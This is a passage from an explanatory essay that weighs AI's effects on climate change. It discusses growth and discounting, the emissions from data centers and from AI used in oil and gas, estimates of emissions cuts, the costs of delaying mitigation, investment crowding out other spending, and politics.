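The next table gives values for damage a hundred years away. In the middle column, the damage is always $1 trillion. In the last column, the damage is $1 trillion if growth is 2%, and otherwise rises or falls in proportion to income.

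| Growth per person | Value today of fixed damage | Value today of damage proportional to income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $32 billion | $12 billion |
| 2% | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 3% | $0.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Even chance of 1% or 3% | $16 billion | $7 billion |

People who are certain of an AI boom have a reason to spend less on preventing climate damage. But uncertainty about growth is a reason to spend more, as in the earlier examples, so the wide disagreement about AI's economic effects weakens the argument for waiting, unless AI also raises the average growth forecast enough to offset this.

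### More output and more emissions

Faster growth also tends to raise emissions. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) added AI to En-ROADS, a climate simulator. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, and governments adopt no new climate policies, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 °C to 3.6 °C, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). Making the economy 25% larger by 2100 would take only about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, less than the survey's median forecast implies for the United States.

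John Sterman explains the effect with electric cars. A household that switches to one can save thousands of dollars a year on fuel and maintenance. If it spends the money on a flight to Disney World, the trip may emit more than the switch avoided.

The average person would still be much better off with the AI growth, despite the extra 0.3 °C of warming. Even on Bilal and Känzig's high estimate of climate damage, that warming would lower world output by roughly 6%. People who suffer the warming without sharing in the growth would be worse off. Sterman thinks the world could still stay below 2 °C with strong climate policies, including a meaningful carbon price.

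### Data centers and company targets

AI and data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and produced about 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from energy. Sterman and Turliuk estimate that AI's own emissions will add about 0.1 °C of warming by 2100. By 2030, data centers could use 3% to 5% of the world's electricity, according to investor Andrew Beebe's Heatmap essay *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026).

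The growth has already pushed companies away from their own climate targets. Google aimed to halve its emissions by 2030 from 2019 levels, but by 2024 they had risen by more than 50%. Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but Elsayed-Ali (2025) reported that its emissions had risen by 29%. Both companies have bought a lot of clean power, and Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* notes that Microsoft matched all its electricity use in 2025 with renewable energy. That matching doesn't cover emissions from making the steel, concrete and chips in its data centers.

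Some of the new power will come from gas. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) describes a Texas gas plant that Chevron plans to build for Microsoft's data centers and a plant for Amazon that would be the largest fossil fuel power station in the United States.

### AI in oil and gas

AI also helps oil companies find new deposits and get more out of old ones. A consultancy cited by Inside Climate News says AI can cut the time needed to analyze a 3D seismic survey from a year to about two weeks.

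Will and Holly Alpine, who left Microsoft and founded a campaign on the subject, worked with two other researchers to estimate AI's effect on emissions. They used a model of the world economy in which AI makes both fossil fuel and renewable energy companies more productive. On balance, emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*. That is 1.2% to 4.8% of energy emissions in 2024, and 3 to 13 times the emissions from data centers.

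Much of the result comes from the size of the fossil fuel industry. Suppose oil and gas supply 50 units of energy and renewables supply 10, and AI helps each grow by 2%. Oil and gas then add 1 unit and renewables only 0.2, so AI would have to increase renewables' growth rate five times as much to add the same amount of energy. The Alpines' model gives a similar ratio, between four and five. The ratio should shrink as renewables take a larger share of the market.

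The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, replied that American producers are raising output while reducing emissions. That reply covers emissions from the producers' own operations, but most emissions from oil and gas come from burning them. A better criticism, made in Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026), is that the model leaves out breakthroughs such as fusion power or long-lasting energy storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the Alpines, said he did not know how anyone could predict and model such advances. In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, Roberts (2026) also asked Holly Alpine and her co-author Maksym Chepeliev whether the model undercounts AI's help for renewables, and whether other companies would replace Microsoft if it stopped selling to oil producers.

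### The optimists' evidence

Nicholas Stern, whose 2006 review called for immediate action on climate change, led the main study on the optimistic side. His team estimated that AI could reduce emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons a year by 2035 through changes in power, transport and food, according to the London School of Economics. That is roughly a tenth of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions, and more than his team expects data centers to add.

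Stern estimated what AI could do if people directed it toward speeding up the adoption of low-carbon technology, a condition Scientific American quotes from the study. The Alpines instead modeled what happens when AI makes companies more productive and markets respond. Both results could be right, since AI could cut emissions by billions of tons if governments steered it and raise them if they didn't.

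Some savings are already measurable. Google used its DeepMind AI to cut the energy used to cool its data centers by 40%. AI can also predict where aircraft will leave contrails, the trails of ice cloud that trap heat, so that pilots can avoid those areas. In 2023, Google and American Airlines reported that this reduced contrails by 54% on 70 test flights. A year later, Google tested a system on 2,400 transatlantic flights over 17 weeks.

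AI's research results also give reason to expect more than efficiency gains. AI can predict protein structures, work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Demis Hassabis, one of the winners, has wondered whether AI might deliver a "perfect battery". In Karger and colleagues' moderate scenario, automated laboratories rapidly improve solar cells by 2030. The average economist saw a 61% chance of AI becoming at least as capable overall as in that scenario.

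### What it costs to wait for AI

Even at the Alpines' highest estimate, ten years of AI in oil and gas would add only 18 billion tons of carbon dioxide, about 2% of the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C. Ten years of global emissions at the current rate would use nearly half of that budget. Most of the harm from relying on AI therefore comes from governments and companies postponing mitigation while they wait.

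After such a delay, the world would have about 21 years instead of 41 to bring emissions to zero. AI would have to help people replace power plants, buildings and grids about twice as fast. Inventing a better battery is only one step toward that, because someone also has to test it, raise money and build factories. AI might speed up those steps too. In the survey's rapid scenario, robots can help in any factory in the world, but the scenarios describe what AI could do, not how quickly people would adopt it.

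Sterman and Turliuk call the early emissions a carbon debt. If AI adds a billion tons a year to emissions for ten years and then saves a billion tons a year for the next ten, the savings cancel the debt, but the planet will still have been warmer in the meantime, and the ice that melted will not quickly return.

### Competition for money and power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $745 billion on data centers in 2026, according to Heatmap. That is more than the roughly $665 billion the IEA expects the world to spend on renewable power plants. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) puts the investment that AI could require at 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share coming from debt.

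Furman explains how this can crowd out other investment. The American economy was already near full capacity, so extra demand from AI leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building shrank at a yearly rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as data centers crowded it out. Wind and solar are also sensitive to interest rates. In the earlier example of a wind farm and a gas plant, a rise in rates from 4% to 5% makes wind power about 8% more expensive and gas power about 2% more expensive.

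Unlike home builders, wind and solar developers can sell to data centers. Companies may spend $7 trillion on data centers by 2030, and about 15% to 20% of that, more than $1 trillion, would go to power. This spending is the best evidence for Huang's claim that AI can finance clean energy, although some of the money will pay for gas plants.

It also matters whether the clean power is new. MIT Sloan describes a technology company that claimed its data center would run on carbon-free electricity from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not grow, so other customers had to get their electricity from other plants on a grid that gets nearly 60% of its power from coal and gas. A contract that pays for a new plant avoids this problem.

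If AI investment collapsed and the stock market gains disappeared, Furman's model implies that US output would lose roughly the 0.6% it gained, and would lose it faster than it gained it. A bust could help or hurt clean energy. Developers would lose some of their richest customers, but interest rates would probably fall, and transformers might become easier to get. However, if borrowers defaulted on the debt that financed the data centers, banks might lend less to everyone, as they did in Spain after 2008. Gas plants that companies had already built for AI could also keep running and sell cheap power to other customers.

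### Whether politics is the real limit

Noah Gordon, who wrote the Jacobin essay, thinks AI may well produce extraordinary inventions before 2050. But he argues that technology may not change politics fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Carbon removal, for example, benefits everyone but earns nobody a profit, and competition discourages AI companies from slowing down even if they mean well. He concludes that AI could probably solve the problem only under public control.

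Gordon compares Huang's promises to Nordhaus's early models, in which future people were rich enough to afford the damage and a "backstop technology" could eventually replace all fossil fuels. The comparison is partly unfair because Nordhaus also wanted a carbon price that started immediately and kept rising, which Huang's argument doesn't include. Schmidt's remark that people are "not organized" to meet climate goals is closer to Gordon's view, because Schmidt blames politics for the failure.

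The best reply to Gordon is that an invention needs much less political support if it is cheap enough. Brian Janous, a data center developer who used to work at Microsoft, told Axios that clean technology is "going to win anyway" and that people should use AI to speed it up. Families in the Philippines don't need a climate policy to buy solar panels that cost less than imported fuel. If AI makes clean energy cheaper almost everywhere, much of the mitigation that now depends on governments will happen through ordinary buying and selling.

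This reply is strong for electricity and cars but weaker for carbon removal. At $500 a ton, removing a billion tons a year costs $500 billion. If AI helped cut the price to $100, governments could raise the money much more easily, but they would still need $100 billion a year for something that earns no profit.

Growth from AI may not make voters more willing to pay for climate mitigation. In the rapid scenario, experts expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of the fall due to AI. Economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth. Kenny's results suggest that higher output would not offset the effect of lost jobs on support for the environment. People who leave work with a secure income might react differently from people who lose their jobs, so the effect could depend heavily on how governments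 share the gains.
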